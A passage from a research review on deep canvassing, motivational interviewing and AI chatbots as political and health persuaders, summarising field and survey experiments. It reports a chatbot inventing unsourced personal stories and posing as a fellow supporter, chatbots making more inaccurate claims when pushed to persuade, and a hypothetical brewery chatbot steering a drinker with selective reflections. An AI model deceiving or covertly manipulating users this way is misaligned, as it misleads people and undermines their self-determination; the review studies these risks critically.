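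### Hearing another person's perspective

Earlier canvasses combined three ways of using stories, which Kalla and Broockman (2023) distinguish in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*

- **Analogic perspective-taking** asks voters to recall an experience of their own that resembles what the other group goes through, such as being judged for being different.
- **Vicarious perspective-giving** asks voters to tell the story of someone they know in that group.
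- **Perspective-getting** means hearing about the experiences of someone in the group.

Their evidence, from three field experiments and a survey experiment, supports perspective-getting. *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms* (2024) describes the survey experiment, in which people saw a picture of someone from another group and did an exercise based on one of the strategies. The video experiment also supports perspective-getting, because voters changed their views after hearing the woman's story even when canvassers did not ask them for a story in return.

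It is less certain why hearing the story works. Kalla and Broockman found that perspective-getting also affected several psychological processes that might reduce prejudice, and concluded that it works through more than one of them. *Assumption Smuggling* challenges this kind of inference. A story might increase empathy and reduce prejudice without the empathy causing the reduction, so finding both effects does not establish that empathy reduced the prejudice.

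The strategy with the best support is convenient for a chatbot because it requires only somebody else's story. A chatbot can also easily ask people about their own lives, but the strategy doesn't require it.

### Listening without added persuasion

The best test of listening separates its effect from that of the stories. In *Listen for a change?*, Santoro, Broockman and colleagues (2025) had 1,485 people in the United States talk by video for about ten minutes about unauthorised immigration with professional canvassers working for the researchers.

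The researchers randomly assigned whether the canvasser in each conversation told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant. They independently randomised whether the canvasser practised skilled, non-judgemental listening. Some people got both, some got only one and some got neither, so the researchers could measure the effect of each technique and whether listening made the story more effective.

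The story reduced prejudice and changed policy attitudes, and the effects lasted at least five weeks. Being listened to gave people a better opinion of the canvasser and made them think more about what they heard, but it didn't make the story more persuasive.

This undermines half of the earlier theory. Listening affected the conversation as psychologists expected, but it did not change attitudes toward immigrants. Itzchakov, Navon and colleagues (2025), in *Harmony in Political Discourse?*, found a similar pattern across several studies. Good listening consistently made speakers more open to people with opposing politics, but it did not change their political attitudes.

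Listening could still matter in door-to-door canvassing. The people in Santoro and colleagues' experiment had already agreed to a video call, whereas a voter can shut the door before the story begins. In the 2018 immigration canvass, about 30 percent of the people who came to the door for the full conversation did not finish it. Respectful listening may keep some of the others talking. It may also make people willing to have a second conversation, an effect that a ten-minute experiment cannot measure.

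The finding is still evidence against the common worry that chatbots will be persuasive simply because they never run out of patience. In the best experiment on human listeners, patience made the persuader more likeable but did not make the message more convincing.

### Chatbots as deep canvassers

Several teams have instructed chatbots to hold a deep canvass or something like it. The study closest to the human version is *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, by Costello, Pennycook and colleagues. They randomly assigned 1,108 US adults to talk with an AI about immigration or to have a similarly structured conversation about smartphones.

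The immigration conversation immediately reduced prejudice by 0.12 standard deviations and increased support for pro-immigrant policies by 0.14. Five weeks later, during the 2024 election campaign, prejudice was still 2.56 points lower on a 0 to 100 scale. An earlier version of the paper, *Deep canvassing using AI*, reported that 30 to 40 percent of the original effects on prejudice and policy attitudes remained, which would be about 0.04 to 0.06 standard deviations.

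The immediate AI effects are close to the effect of 0.12 among people who began the human immigration canvass. But the human figure averages surveys taken over several months, while much of the AI effect seems to have disappeared within five weeks. The canvassers also met people who had not expected to discuss immigration that day.

Costello and colleagues then used an AI system to analyse the transcripts. Attitudes changed most in conversations where the chatbot asked about the person's experience of immigration, the person said they had none, and the chatbot told a specific immigrant's story. Purely informational exchanges did not predict change. This agrees with the research on human persuaders, but nobody randomised which conversations included a story. People with no experience of immigration may have weaker opinions, which would make them easier to persuade by any method.

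Chen and colleagues compared a chatbot with a recorded human story in an experiment with 5,198 people. They based the chatbot's instructions on training materials from the canvassing experiments and asked it to argue that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower university fees available to state residents. Other participants watched a three-minute video of a teacher who supported the policy because he had taught excellent students who could not afford university. A placebo group watched an unrelated video.

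The chatbot moved attitudes by 0.36 points on a five-point scale and the teacher by 0.35. Five weeks later, a little over half of each effect remained (0.21 and 0.20). The chatbot was therefore about as persuasive as a good story, but it may not have persuaded people by telling one. In a sample conversation from the study, it mostly argues, acknowledging a participant's concerns and then explaining why many students have no legal route to residency.

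In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) assigned 2,877 US adults either to discuss transgender rights with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about six exchanges or to have no conversation. The chatbot followed steps inspired by deep canvassing and tried to match its case to each person's moral values.

The conversation raised warmth toward transgender people by 4 to 5 points out of 100. It also increased people's stated willingness to take supportive actions by 0.23 to 0.28 standard deviations and support for transgender rights by around 0.1. But 12.2 percent of the people assigned to the chatbot dropped out, against 1.5 percent of the comparison group. If those who disliked its message left, the remaining people would be more sympathetic than the full group assigned to the chatbot. Statistical adjustments barely changed the estimates, but under worst-case assumptions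 about the dropouts, only the effect on willingness to act remained above zero. Giving the comparison group a placebo conversation would have made dropout more equal.

A week later, none of the effects was reliably different from zero, and Crabtree and colleagues conclude that the gains faded. With the fullest adjustment, the effect on willingness to act clearly faded, from 0.23 to 0.04 standard deviations, and the effect on warmth fell from 3.9 points to 1.7. The effect on support for rights, however, may not have faded. The estimate hardly changed, going from 0.088 to 0.087, but it was too imprecise to distinguish from zero because far fewer people answered the second survey.

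Dropout also weakens the evidence in *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents* (Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The study's social media chatbot detected what a person was talking about and replied with scripted information and stories about other people, adapted from an earlier canvass on transgender rights. The effects were positive and statistically significant after adjustment, but the range of possible effects included zero once the researchers allowed for uneven dropout.

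### Four kinds of conversation about refugees

A further study compared different kinds of AI conversation directly. Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues (2026), in *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees*, ran three experiments with 1,358 people in total. Each person had one of these conversations with a chatbot, or belonged to a comparison group:

- **Role-play:** the chatbot placed the person in the position of a refugee, for example leaving home or reaching a border, and asked what they thought and felt.
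- **Empathy:** the chatbot asked the person to consider the fear, loss and uncertainty that refugees face.
- **Interview:** the chatbot asked open questions and reflected the person's answers back supportively, without adding facts or counterarguments.
- **Debunking:** the chatbot answered the person's concerns with factual corrections.

The table shows how much more each conversation changed attitudes than a neutral chat about cats and dogs, in points on a 0 to 100 scale. "Support" covers willingness to help refugees and a sense of responsibility for doing so. An asterisk marks an effect that chance could easily explain.

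| Conversation | UK, support | UK, policy | Kenya, support | Kenya, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 9.7 | 5.7 | 12.6 | 6.0 |
| Empathy | 3.6 | 2.5 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| Interview | 2.9 | 1.0* | 5.5 | 0.9* |
| Debunking | 1.1* | 1.3* | 6.9 | 6.4 |

The British results resemble those from human canvassing. Placing people inside a story had the largest effect, corrections had little effect, and a chatbot that mostly listened did only slightly better than one that corrected people. In Kenya, however, debunking worked about as well as empathy. Only 250 people took part there, so small differences between the types of conversation mean little, but the result is a reason not to assume that facts persuade poorly everywhere.

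The role-play conversations were also longer, with twelve rounds against six for the others and four for the neutral chat, but their effect on support for refugees remained largely intact after adjusting for time. In both countries, role-play also raised that support more than a written flyer of facts did. None of the conversations changed people's general impression of refugees, such as how warm or trustworthy they seemed.

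The third experiment, again in the UK, followed people for two weeks. At the end, support was 5.9 points higher among people who had done the role-play than among those who had the neutral chat, and policy attitudes were 9.6 points more favourable. Neither difference was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The effect may well last, but the experiment was too small to show that it does.

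In *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?*, Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst (2026) had a chatbot talk with 658 White Americans about Latin American immigrants. In some conversations, the chatbot emphasised a shared American identity, either alone or alongside immigrants' own heritage. People became less likely to see immigrants as a separate group and more willing to act on their behalf, but the conversations had no significant direct effect on behaviour or on how much people valued diversity.

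Handing the conversation to a chatbot would also remove a possible benefit to the canvasser. Kalla and Broockman argue in *Voter Outreach Campaigns Can Reduce Affective Polarization among Implementing Political Activists* that activists can become less hostile to the other side by hearing voters' perspectives.

### Stories from a system with no life of its own

Practitioners consider exchanging stories essential to deep canvassing. *Deep Canvass Deep Change* (Immigration Strategic Messaging Project, 2019) defines it as "two-way, vulnerable story-sharing". A chatbot can respond to a person's story and tell a true one about someone else, but it has no honest story of its own to offer in return.

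The person telling a story evidently does not have to be its subject. The best available test of this is the video experiment, in which the canvassers had not lived through the incident in the restaurant and did not know the woman who had. In the version without personal stories, only 19 percent of them told one of their own, compared with 85 percent in the other version, but the effect was 0.08 standard deviations in both. In the immigration canvass, canvassers who were not immigrants were also persuasive.

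This evidence has limits when applied to a chatbot. The estimates from the video experiment are too imprecise to rule out a meaningful benefit from adding personal stories. Voters also saw and heard a real woman in the video, and a human canvasser was at the door to discuss what she said. A chatbot could show the same video, but a typed summary might be less moving.

Chen and colleagues had their chatbot tell some participants that it was human and others that it was an AI. The difference in persuasion was 0.00 points on the five-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.07. At five weeks it was 0.02 points, still indistinguishable from zero. This suggests that a chatbot gains little or no persuasive advantage from claiming to be human, though the comparison does not isolate the effect of an invented life story.

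A chatbot can easily cross the line between honest and dishonest stories. Crabtree and colleagues told their chatbot it could use simulated personal stories. In one conversation it wrote "For those of us who believe in compassion and fairness", as though it were a fellow supporter. In another exchange they print, it mentions a mother who grew closer to her transgender son, without saying who she is or where the story comes from. A story about someone else can be as false as a first-person one, and a user has no easy way to check.

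None of these experiments compared true stories with invented ones. The comparison matters because a language model can make up a different immigrant or mother for every listener, to suit that person's age, town and worries. If invented stories persuade better than true ones, anyone using a chatbot to change minds will have a reason to prefer them. Role-play can use fiction without deceiving the user, who knows that the journey to the border is imaginary. It was also the most persuasive type of conversation in the British refugee experiments.

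## Motivational interviewing and self-persuasion

Near the end of a deep canvass, the canvasser asks voters to say aloud how their experience relates to a policy. Motivational interviewing consists mainly of this kind of self-persuasion. *Supporting and Non-Stigmatizing Communication in the Process of Weight Change* traces the method to the treatment of alcohol problems. William Miller first described it in 1983 and later developed it with Stephen Rollnick.

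Motivational interviewing assumes that people with a harmful habit usually want both to change it and to keep it. As *Behavior change* explains, well-meant advice can then feel like an attack on their freedom of choice. A drinker whose doctor tells him to stop is likely to answer with reasons for drinking, and may come away more attached to them. A counsellor using motivational interviewing tries to get him to give reasons for stopping instead. Counsellors call a client's statements in favour of change "change talk" and those against it "sustain talk".

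*Mechanisms of Motivational Interviewing for Antiretroviral Medication Adherence in People with HIV* (Hogan, Catley and colleagues, 2020) describes the theory behind motivational interviewing. The technical part of the theory holds that certain counselling skills draw out "change talk", in which clients argue for a change, and that hearing themselves do so helps cause the change. The relational part holds that the counsellor's empathy and respect for the client's choices also help, either directly or by drawing out more change talk.

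If the technical part is right, a chatbot could persuade people without facts, stories or personal experience, just by asking good questions and responding well to the answers.

### A short conversation with a drinker

The basic techniques are open questions, reflections, affirmations and summaries. Suppose a counsellor uses them with a man who drinks five or six beers most evenings and has come because his wife is worried.

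The counsellor begins by asking the client what he makes of his wife's worry. This is an **open question**, one he can't answer with yes or no. He says that she exaggerates and that beer is the only thing that helps him unwind (sustain talk). He adds that he slept through his son's last two football matches and isn't proud of it (change talk).

The counsellor could respond to either remark and chooses the second. A simple **reflection** would repeat it in other words. The counsellor uses a complex reflection, which adds a meaning the client has only implied, and says that being at those matches matters to him. The client agrees and says he wants his Saturday mornings back (change talk).

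When the client mentions that he once gave up drinking for all of January, the counsellor offers an **affirmation**, a remark that recognises a strength, by saying that a month without a drink took determination. He says he supposes he could do it again (change talk), though probably not over Christmas (sustain talk).

Finally, the counsellor gives a **summary**, saying that beer helps him relax, but he is missing matches he cares about, and he has stopped before. The counsellor asks what he would like to do. He says he will stay off the beer on Fridays, which is both change talk and a commitment.

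The counsellor steered the conversation by choosing which remarks to reflect back and by ending the summary on the client's reasons for drinking less. The counsellor gave no advice and no facts about alcohol.

Researchers who study recordings of such sessions count both kinds of talk, and some also score each statement's strength. *Impact of Computer-Mediated Versus Face-to-Face Motivational-Type Interviews on Participants' Language* (Llanes, Amastae and colleagues, 2025) describes a scale from −5 to 5, on which "I will probably quit" scores 2 and a vow to quit that expresses no doubt scores 5.

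### Effects on drinking, drug use and smoking

Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, published the largest recent review of the method's effects on substance use, *Does motivational interviewing help people reduce their use of alcohol, drugs* (2023). The review pooled 93 randomised trials of face-to-face interviewing with 22,776 people. The table gives effects on substance use in standard deviations, with positive numbers favouring motivational interviewing. An asterisk marks an estimate whose 95 percent confidence interval includes zero.

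| Compared with | Straight afterwards | Short term | Medium term | Long term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.12* |
| Usual treatment | −0.14 | 0.07* | 0.12 | 0.06* |
| Assessment and feedback | not measured | 0.09* | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Another active treatment | 0.07* | 0.05* | 0.08* | 0.03* |

The reviewers had moderate confidence in the two estimates of 0.24. They rated the certainty of every other estimate low or very low, partly because 69 of the 93 trials had a high risk of bias in at least one respect. Each column draws on different trials, so the drop from 0.48 to 0.12 in the first row does not show that the effect faded in the same people. The 0.48 comes from only 471 people and has an interval from 0.07 to 0.89.

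Motivational interviewing seems to work better than no treatment, but hardly better than other active treatments, such as an educational programme about alcohol and drugs. Much of its benefit may therefore come from having any serious conversation about drinking or drug use. The best evidence that the counselling itself adds something comes from comparing it with assessment and feedback, in which people received relevant reading material and could ask questions but had no counselling. However, the long-term estimate for that comparison comes from only three trials.

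Five trials with 1,495 people provide weak evidence against the theory that motivational interviewing works by making people more willing to change. Readiness to change was only 0.05 standard deviations higher than with no intervention, a difference that chance could easily explain, but the certainty of this estimate is very low.

The evidence on smoking is weaker still. In *Motivational interviewing for smoking cessation*, Lindson, Thompson and colleagues (2019) found too little evidence to tell whether the method helps people stop smoking, compared with no help or other kinds of support, or whether more intensive interviewing works better. According to Cochrane's *Does motivational interviewing help people quit smoking*, the studies had design problems, too little data and very different results. This matters for chatbots because developers have tested motivational interviewing chatbots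 on smokers more than on any other group.

### Testing the theory link by link

To test whether motivational interviewing works through change talk, researchers code recorded sessions and compare what counsellors did, what clients said and what clients did later. *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process* (Magill, Apodaca and colleagues, 2018) combined 36 such studies, with 3,025 participants in total. In the table, "risky behaviour" means mostly drinking and drug use at follow-up, and an asterisk marks a correlation that chance could easily explain.

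| First variable | Second variable | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Use of recommended techniques | Amount of change talk | 0.55 |
| Use of recommended techniques | Amount of sustain talk | 0.40 |
| Confrontation, warnings and unsolicited advice | Amount of sustain talk | 0.16 |
| Recommended techniques as a share of all techniques | Change talk as a share of both kinds of talk | 0.11 |
| Amount of change talk | Risky behaviour | about 0* |
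| Amount of sustain talk | Risky behaviour | 0.19 |
| Change talk as a share of both kinds of talk | Risky behaviour | −0.16 |
| Counsellor's empathy | Risky behaviour | −0.04* |

The theory predicts that good technique will raise change talk and lower sustain talk, but in these studies it was associated with more of both. This is partly because longer sessions contain more of both kinds of talk. Inviting clients to explore mixed feelings is also likely to bring out both sides. In studies of what clients said immediately after a recommended technique, change talk was more likely than sustain talk, which is closer to what the theory predicts.

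Sustain talk, in which clients defend the habit, predicted worse outcomes. The amount of change talk, in which they give reasons to quit, did not predict what they did later. The balance between the two did, but this may be largely because of the sustain talk. A counsellor may therefore help more by giving clients less cause to defend the habit than by getting them to argue against it.

*Temporal pathways of change in two randomized controlled trials* (Singla, Hollon and colleagues, 2019) found a similar result among 50 men with harmful drinking in Goa, India. Raters scored the counsellor's skill in the first session and the client's talk in the second, and interviewers asked about drinking three months after enrolment. Less sustain talk predicted less drinking, while change talk did not predict drinking. The analysis was exploratory and the sample was small, but measuring each step before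 the next makes the evidence somewhat stronger than that from a study that measures everything in one session.

Even where the links hold, they are weak. Multiplying 0.11 by 0.16 gives a rough estimate that a counsellor whose technique was one standard deviation better would, through the balance of talk, reduce risky behaviour by about 0.02 standard deviations. Magill and colleagues conclude that more must be happening in these sessions than the theory specifies.

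None of these correlations establishes cause. A client who has already decided to cut down will talk more about it and then do it, even if the talking contributes nothing. Clients may also influence counsellors, since it is easier to encourage someone who wants to change.

Hogan and colleagues studied 62 adults with HIV, whose pill bottles electronically recorded each opening, and found no support at all for the chain from interviewing technique to change talk to behavior. Sessions with more of the recommended techniques had more talk both for and against change, but talk for change made up a smaller share. None of these measures predicted whether people got better at taking their medicine on time. The study tracked pill-taking only in the weeks just before and after one session, and people miss doses for reasons other than low motivation.

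Defenders of the theory can reply that simple counts are too crude, because "I might cut down one day" scores the same as a firm promise. In *Do what you say and say what you are going to do*, Magill, Bernstein and Hoadley (2019) did find that some types of change and sustain talk predict outcomes better than others.

The meta-analysis is weaker evidence against the importance of empathy than it seems. Counsellors in clinical trials are carefully trained and supervised, and those in the meta-analysis averaged 4.3 out of 5 for empathy. A study can't show much about the effect of low empathy if nearly all its counsellors are empathic. *Mechanisms of Action of Brief Alcohol Interventions Remain Largely Unknown* (Gaume, McCambridge and colleagues, 2014) describes a study that deliberately used 18 counsellors ranging from beginners to experts. Young men whose sessions scored high on empathy and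 related qualities had better drinking outcomes than men who received no intervention, but those whose sessions scored low did not. In Goa, warmer and more collaborative counselling was also associated with less sustain talk and, through it, less drinking.

### Experiments that changed the conversation

A few trials have varied part of the interview, which gives better evidence than coding recordings of sessions. Gaume and colleagues review several of these trials, nearly all with US college students.

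One study tested the common exercise of listing the pros and cons of a habit. A month later, students who had an ordinary motivational interview had improved more on every drinking measure than students who only completed an assessment, but students whose interview included the exercise had not. This does not establish that the two interviews differed in effect, but a later meta-analysis also found smaller reductions in drinking when interventions included the exercise. Asking people to list the pros of drinking invites sustain talk, and Miller and a colleague, Gary Rose, have since advised counsellors to leave the exercise out when the aim is change.

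Another trial separated the effect of the interview from that of information by randomly assigning 279 heavy-drinking students to an interview, personalised feedback on their drinking, both or neither. Six months later, the combination had reduced drinking by 0.54 standard deviations compared with neither. Neither the interview nor the feedback had a detectable effect alone. If this is right, people talk themselves into drinking less only when they have a new fact to talk about, such as how their drinking compares with other students'. However, two smaller trials found that adding feedback made no difference, while a larger one found the combination most effective.

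### Typing instead of talking

Most chatbot conversations are typed, and people may say less, or mean it less, when they type. Llanes and colleagues tested this in 2015 with 150 university students who had mixed feelings about how much cannabis they used. They randomly assigned half the students to talk face to face with a human interviewer and half to exchange instant messages with one in the next room. The interviewers followed the same script with both groups.

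The typed interviews took three times as long (38 minutes against 13) and produced half as many words. Students also made about half as many separate statements, 50 on average against 98. But change talk and sustain talk each made up a similar share of statements in both formats. A chatbot would probably narrow the gap in time, because it writes its side almost instantly.

Two months later, students who had talked reported using cannabis 12.4 times on average and those who had typed 10.0 times, a difference that chance could easily explain. The trial is poor evidence that the two formats work equally well, because possibly neither worked. It had no group without an interview, and the interviewers deliberately stayed neutral about whether students should use less. A quarter of the students did not return for the follow-up, and nearly a third of the original students had never used cannabis,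 so they had nothing to reduce.

One result weakly suggests that typed words might count for less than spoken ones. The link between the strength of students' commitment and their later cannabis use differed between the formats, and stronger commitment was associated with less use only among students who had talked. But the link was not statistically significant in either group alone, so a larger trial is needed to test the difference.

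### Chatbots that conduct the interview

Researchers have much more evidence that AI can conduct motivational interviewing as a good counsellor would (fidelity) than that these conversations change what people do afterwards.

*New Doc on the Block* (Karve, Calpey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies, published up to February 2025, of AI systems that deliver motivational interviewing. Users generally found the systems acceptable, though some missed human warmth. Several studies reported that people felt less judged by the systems than by a human counsellor. Six studies assessed how closely the systems followed the principles of motivational interviewing. In one of these, 88 percent of the reflections written by GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, met the researchers' criteria. That study tested only single replies, and a chatbot that writes good reflections may still handle a whole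 session badly.

Only three of the 15 studies were randomised trials. All three recruited smokers and used chatbots that follow fixed rules, so we can learn little from them about systems built on large language models. One trial compared a chatbot that used motivational interviewing with a neutral one, and the other two used a confrontational chatbot as the comparison. Doing better than a confrontational chatbot would be weak evidence that motivational interviewing works, since confrontation may itself make smokers defend smoking.

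Karve and colleagues count three of their 15 studies as showing significant changes in behaviour, which overstates the evidence. In one, the change was a stronger intention to quit. In another, 101 people reported fewer cravings and less substance use after using a chatbot, but there was no comparison group, and people often seek help when a habit is at its worst and would have improved anyway. None of the 15 studies measured long-term behaviour.

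The most detailed comparison with human therapists is also about fidelity. *Alignment of Large Language Model Responses With Human Therapists in Motivational Interviewing* (Teferra, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 154 sessions from an existing set of transcripts of publicly available videos, some of them demonstrations or role-plays. At each of 3,706 points where the therapist spoke, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, wrote its own reply to the conversation so far.

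The model's replies were not very similar in meaning to the therapists', averaging 0.29 on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). An automated rating of how well they suited the conversation was higher, at 0.72 out of 1. Both figures are hard to interpret without knowing how closely a second therapist would have matched the first. The differences in style are more informative. The model wrote much longer replies, and it kept reflecting and empathising when the therapist checked a detail or ended the session. No client read the model's replies, so the study could not measure any effect on motivation or drinking.

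Real users have talked with MIBot, a chatbot developed in Toronto for smokers. It asks scripted questions and uses a language model to reflect each answer. The script asks what people like most about smoking, and what else they like about it, before asking what they dislike. Given the pros-and-cons trials, this may be a mistake.

Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of ChatGPT Exposure on User Interactions*, ran the same version of MIBot with 143 people just before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and with 129 others six months later. The second group was less satisfied and found the chatbot less empathic. The groups may have differed in other ways, but the most likely explanation is that ChatGPT had raised people's expectations. If so, ratings of a chatbot's empathy go out of date quickly, even when the chatbot stays the same. They also asked people a week later how important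 quitting was to them and how confident and ready they felt, but had no untreated group, so they could not tell how much of any change MIBot had caused.

*Can Conversational AI Counsel for Change?* (2025) describes a newer system, in which a large language model adapts motivational interviewing to people's readiness to change their diet. Its main outcome is what people intend to eat rather than what they actually eat.

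A chatbot that did motivational interviewing as well as human counsellors would probably have a small effect, because human counsellors have a small effect. It could offer far more sessions, but most trials with human counsellors tested only a few, so they don't help much in predicting the effect of fifty.

### People with no wish to change

The technical part of the method assumes that the client is already ambivalent. *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved* argues that people usually are ambivalent about important decisions, and that they have reasons to do something even when they are not motivated to do it. On this view, a skilled interviewer can nearly always find some change talk to work with.

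Some evidence supports this. Participants in three-quarters of the samples that Magill and colleagues analysed were not seeking treatment, and the balance of their talk predicted later behaviour about as well as it did among people who were seeking it. But someone who isn't seeking treatment may still want to drink less. Almost every drinker knows some reasons to cut down, and many have tried.

In politics, voters often see no argument for a policy, so an interviewer has no reasons to draw out. This may be why motivational interviewing has had little effect on political opinions. In the refugee experiments, the chatbot that asked open questions and reflected people's answers back to them had no detectable effect on policy attitudes in either country, and skilled human listening added nothing to the effect of a persuasive story about immigration.

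So motivational interviewing is unlikely to give people a goal from nothing. It could more plausibly tip someone who is torn, for example about leaving a job, a marriage or a church, towards the side the interviewer prefers. The techniques work in either direction. A brewery's chatbot could ask the man in the earlier example what he enjoys about a beer after work, reflect back that he has earned it, and leave the football matches out of its summary. He might not notice any pressure, because every reason would be his own.

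Keeping a habit going may even be easier than ending it, if the correlation between sustain talk and worse outcomes is causal. A chatbot that agrees too readily could help sustain a habit without anyone intending it, by affirming whatever reasons the user gives for carrying on.

The profession's standards rule out imposing a goal. *Evidence for motivational interviewing in educational settings among medical schools* lists persuasion, confrontation and unsolicited advice as inconsistent with the method, and includes respect for the client's self-determination as part of it. *Supporting and Non-Stigmatizing Communication* states that change should come from the patient's initiative.

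These standards partly conflict with the method itself. Llanes and colleagues acknowledge that a standard interview subtly guides people towards a particular behaviour. They removed that guidance from their own interviews because cannabis was becoming legal in much of the United States and they did not want to favour either choice. Counsellors can defend the guidance when a client has come for help with drinking, since the goal is then at least partly the client's. That defence fails if the interviewer works for someone who profits from the outcome. The usual fidelity ratings would not reliably detect this, because they measure how the interviewer talks, and the brewery's chatbot could ask open questions and reflect the answers as skilfully as a counsellor.

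## Arguments and facts in human and AI conversations

Chatbots have usually been most persuasive when they argued, and in several experiments they did best when they used many facts. Research on human persuaders gives little reason to expect facts to be very persuasive. The 2018 immigration canvass had no detectable effect when canvassers kept the arguments and dropped the stories, and motivational interviewers avoid arguing altogether.

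### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) provides the broadest evidence. Its three survey experiments tested 19 language models on 707 political issues and collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes with a model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again.

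The table shows how many points each change added to the persuasive effect, and how large the effect was without it.

| Change | Points added | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4.5) | 3.6 | 6.9 |
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies, open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
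| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies, commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Ten times the computing power in training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 | 8.5 |

After a model has learned from its initial mass of text, its developer trains it further, and this post-training shapes how the model answers people. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, although researchers think the two are the same size. By the study's estimates, a model trained with a hundred times as much computing power would be only 3.2 points more persuasive.

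The researchers also tried post-training aimed directly at persuasion. They trained a separate model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This made a small, freely available model at least as persuasive as the August version of GPT-4o, so a persuasive chatbot need not be expensive. Training models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations made them almost no more persuasive.

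To compare styles of persuasion, the researchers randomly gave the models one of eight sets of instructions. Instructions to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points. Telling the model only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points. Instructions to practise deep canvassing or to appeal to the person's moral values were less effective than that.

This is a poor test of deep canvassing. The chatbot had to draw out the person's views before it argued, which used up much of a nine-minute conversation. People may also find an AI's sympathy less convincing than a canvasser's. It does show that imitating a canvasser is not the most persuasive strategy for a chatbot in a short conversation.

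### Conversation and tailoring

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear benefit from conversation. They ran two experiments with 3,681 Americans, one on immigration and one on teachers' political views in the classroom. They used GPT-4 to try to change people's minds with a generic message, a message tailored to the person, a six-turn argument or a six-turn motivational interview. Most effects were between 2.5 and 4 points. The interview was often the weakest, and it had no detectable effect on views about immigration.

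The experiments were large enough to detect differences of about 1.5 points, so they would probably have found a gain as large as the one in the *Science* study. But the conversations took a few minutes at most. Argyle and colleagues also designed them to make much the same arguments as the messages, and checked that they did. In the *Science* study, a conversation of about seven turns could include far more material than a 200-word message. Conversation may therefore persuade mainly because it lets the chatbot say more.

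*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) supports this explanation. In the study, Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. An AI then answered that evidence, either in a dialogue or in a single message written for that person. Even the single message reduced belief substantially.

Tailoring messages to the individual has also added little persuasive effect. In the *Science* study, some models received the person's first rating and written reasons for it. Others were also trained on details such as age, education and party, or used those details to choose between replies. None of these methods added more than a point. Argyle and colleagues likewise found no detectable advantage for their tailored message over the generic one.

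Tailoring can only help if different people respond to different arguments, and these results suggest that mostly the same arguments work on everyone. But both studies tested the value of a short profile. Even without a profile, a chatbot can respond to whatever the person types, and a chatbot that someone has confided in for a year would have information about them that surveys don't collect.

### More claims, less accuracy

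The models in the *Science* study made 466,769 checkable claims. An AI system with web search rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81 percent of the claims as more accurate than not.

The models were less accurate when they were told to use facts and evidence. With those instructions, the March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62 percent were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78 percent were accurate. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70 to 56 percent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 percent in another.

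The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination. They also made four times as many claims (22.5 versus 5.6), and a larger share of those claims were inaccurate (30 percent versus 16 percent).

False claims do not seem to explain why these chatbots were persuasive. Telling one model to invent information did not make it more persuasive, though this was a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims had no detectable extra effect once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

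But listeners don't seem to punish false claims either. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. A developer who trains a chatbot only to persuade therefore has little reason to keep it accurate. The errors may also be more common on one political side. Lin and colleagues found that chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in the United States, Canada and Poland.

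### Lay people, debaters and professional canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four experiments that compared AI with increasingly skilled human persuaders, in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten UK policy positions in a typed conversation that usually lasted about 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a person or an AI. The AI models were instructed to use facts, while the humans could argue however they liked.

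The table gives each group's effect in points, compared with a chat about something non-political, and the AI's lead over that group.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | About 13 earlier conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
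| Coached debaters | 43 | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Issues sent a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The first experiment tested lay people, tournament winners and elite debaters. The tournament winners were roughly the best tenth of 1,154 people who had competed over four rounds to change strangers' minds. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions that everyone argued for. The best performers could win up to £1,000.

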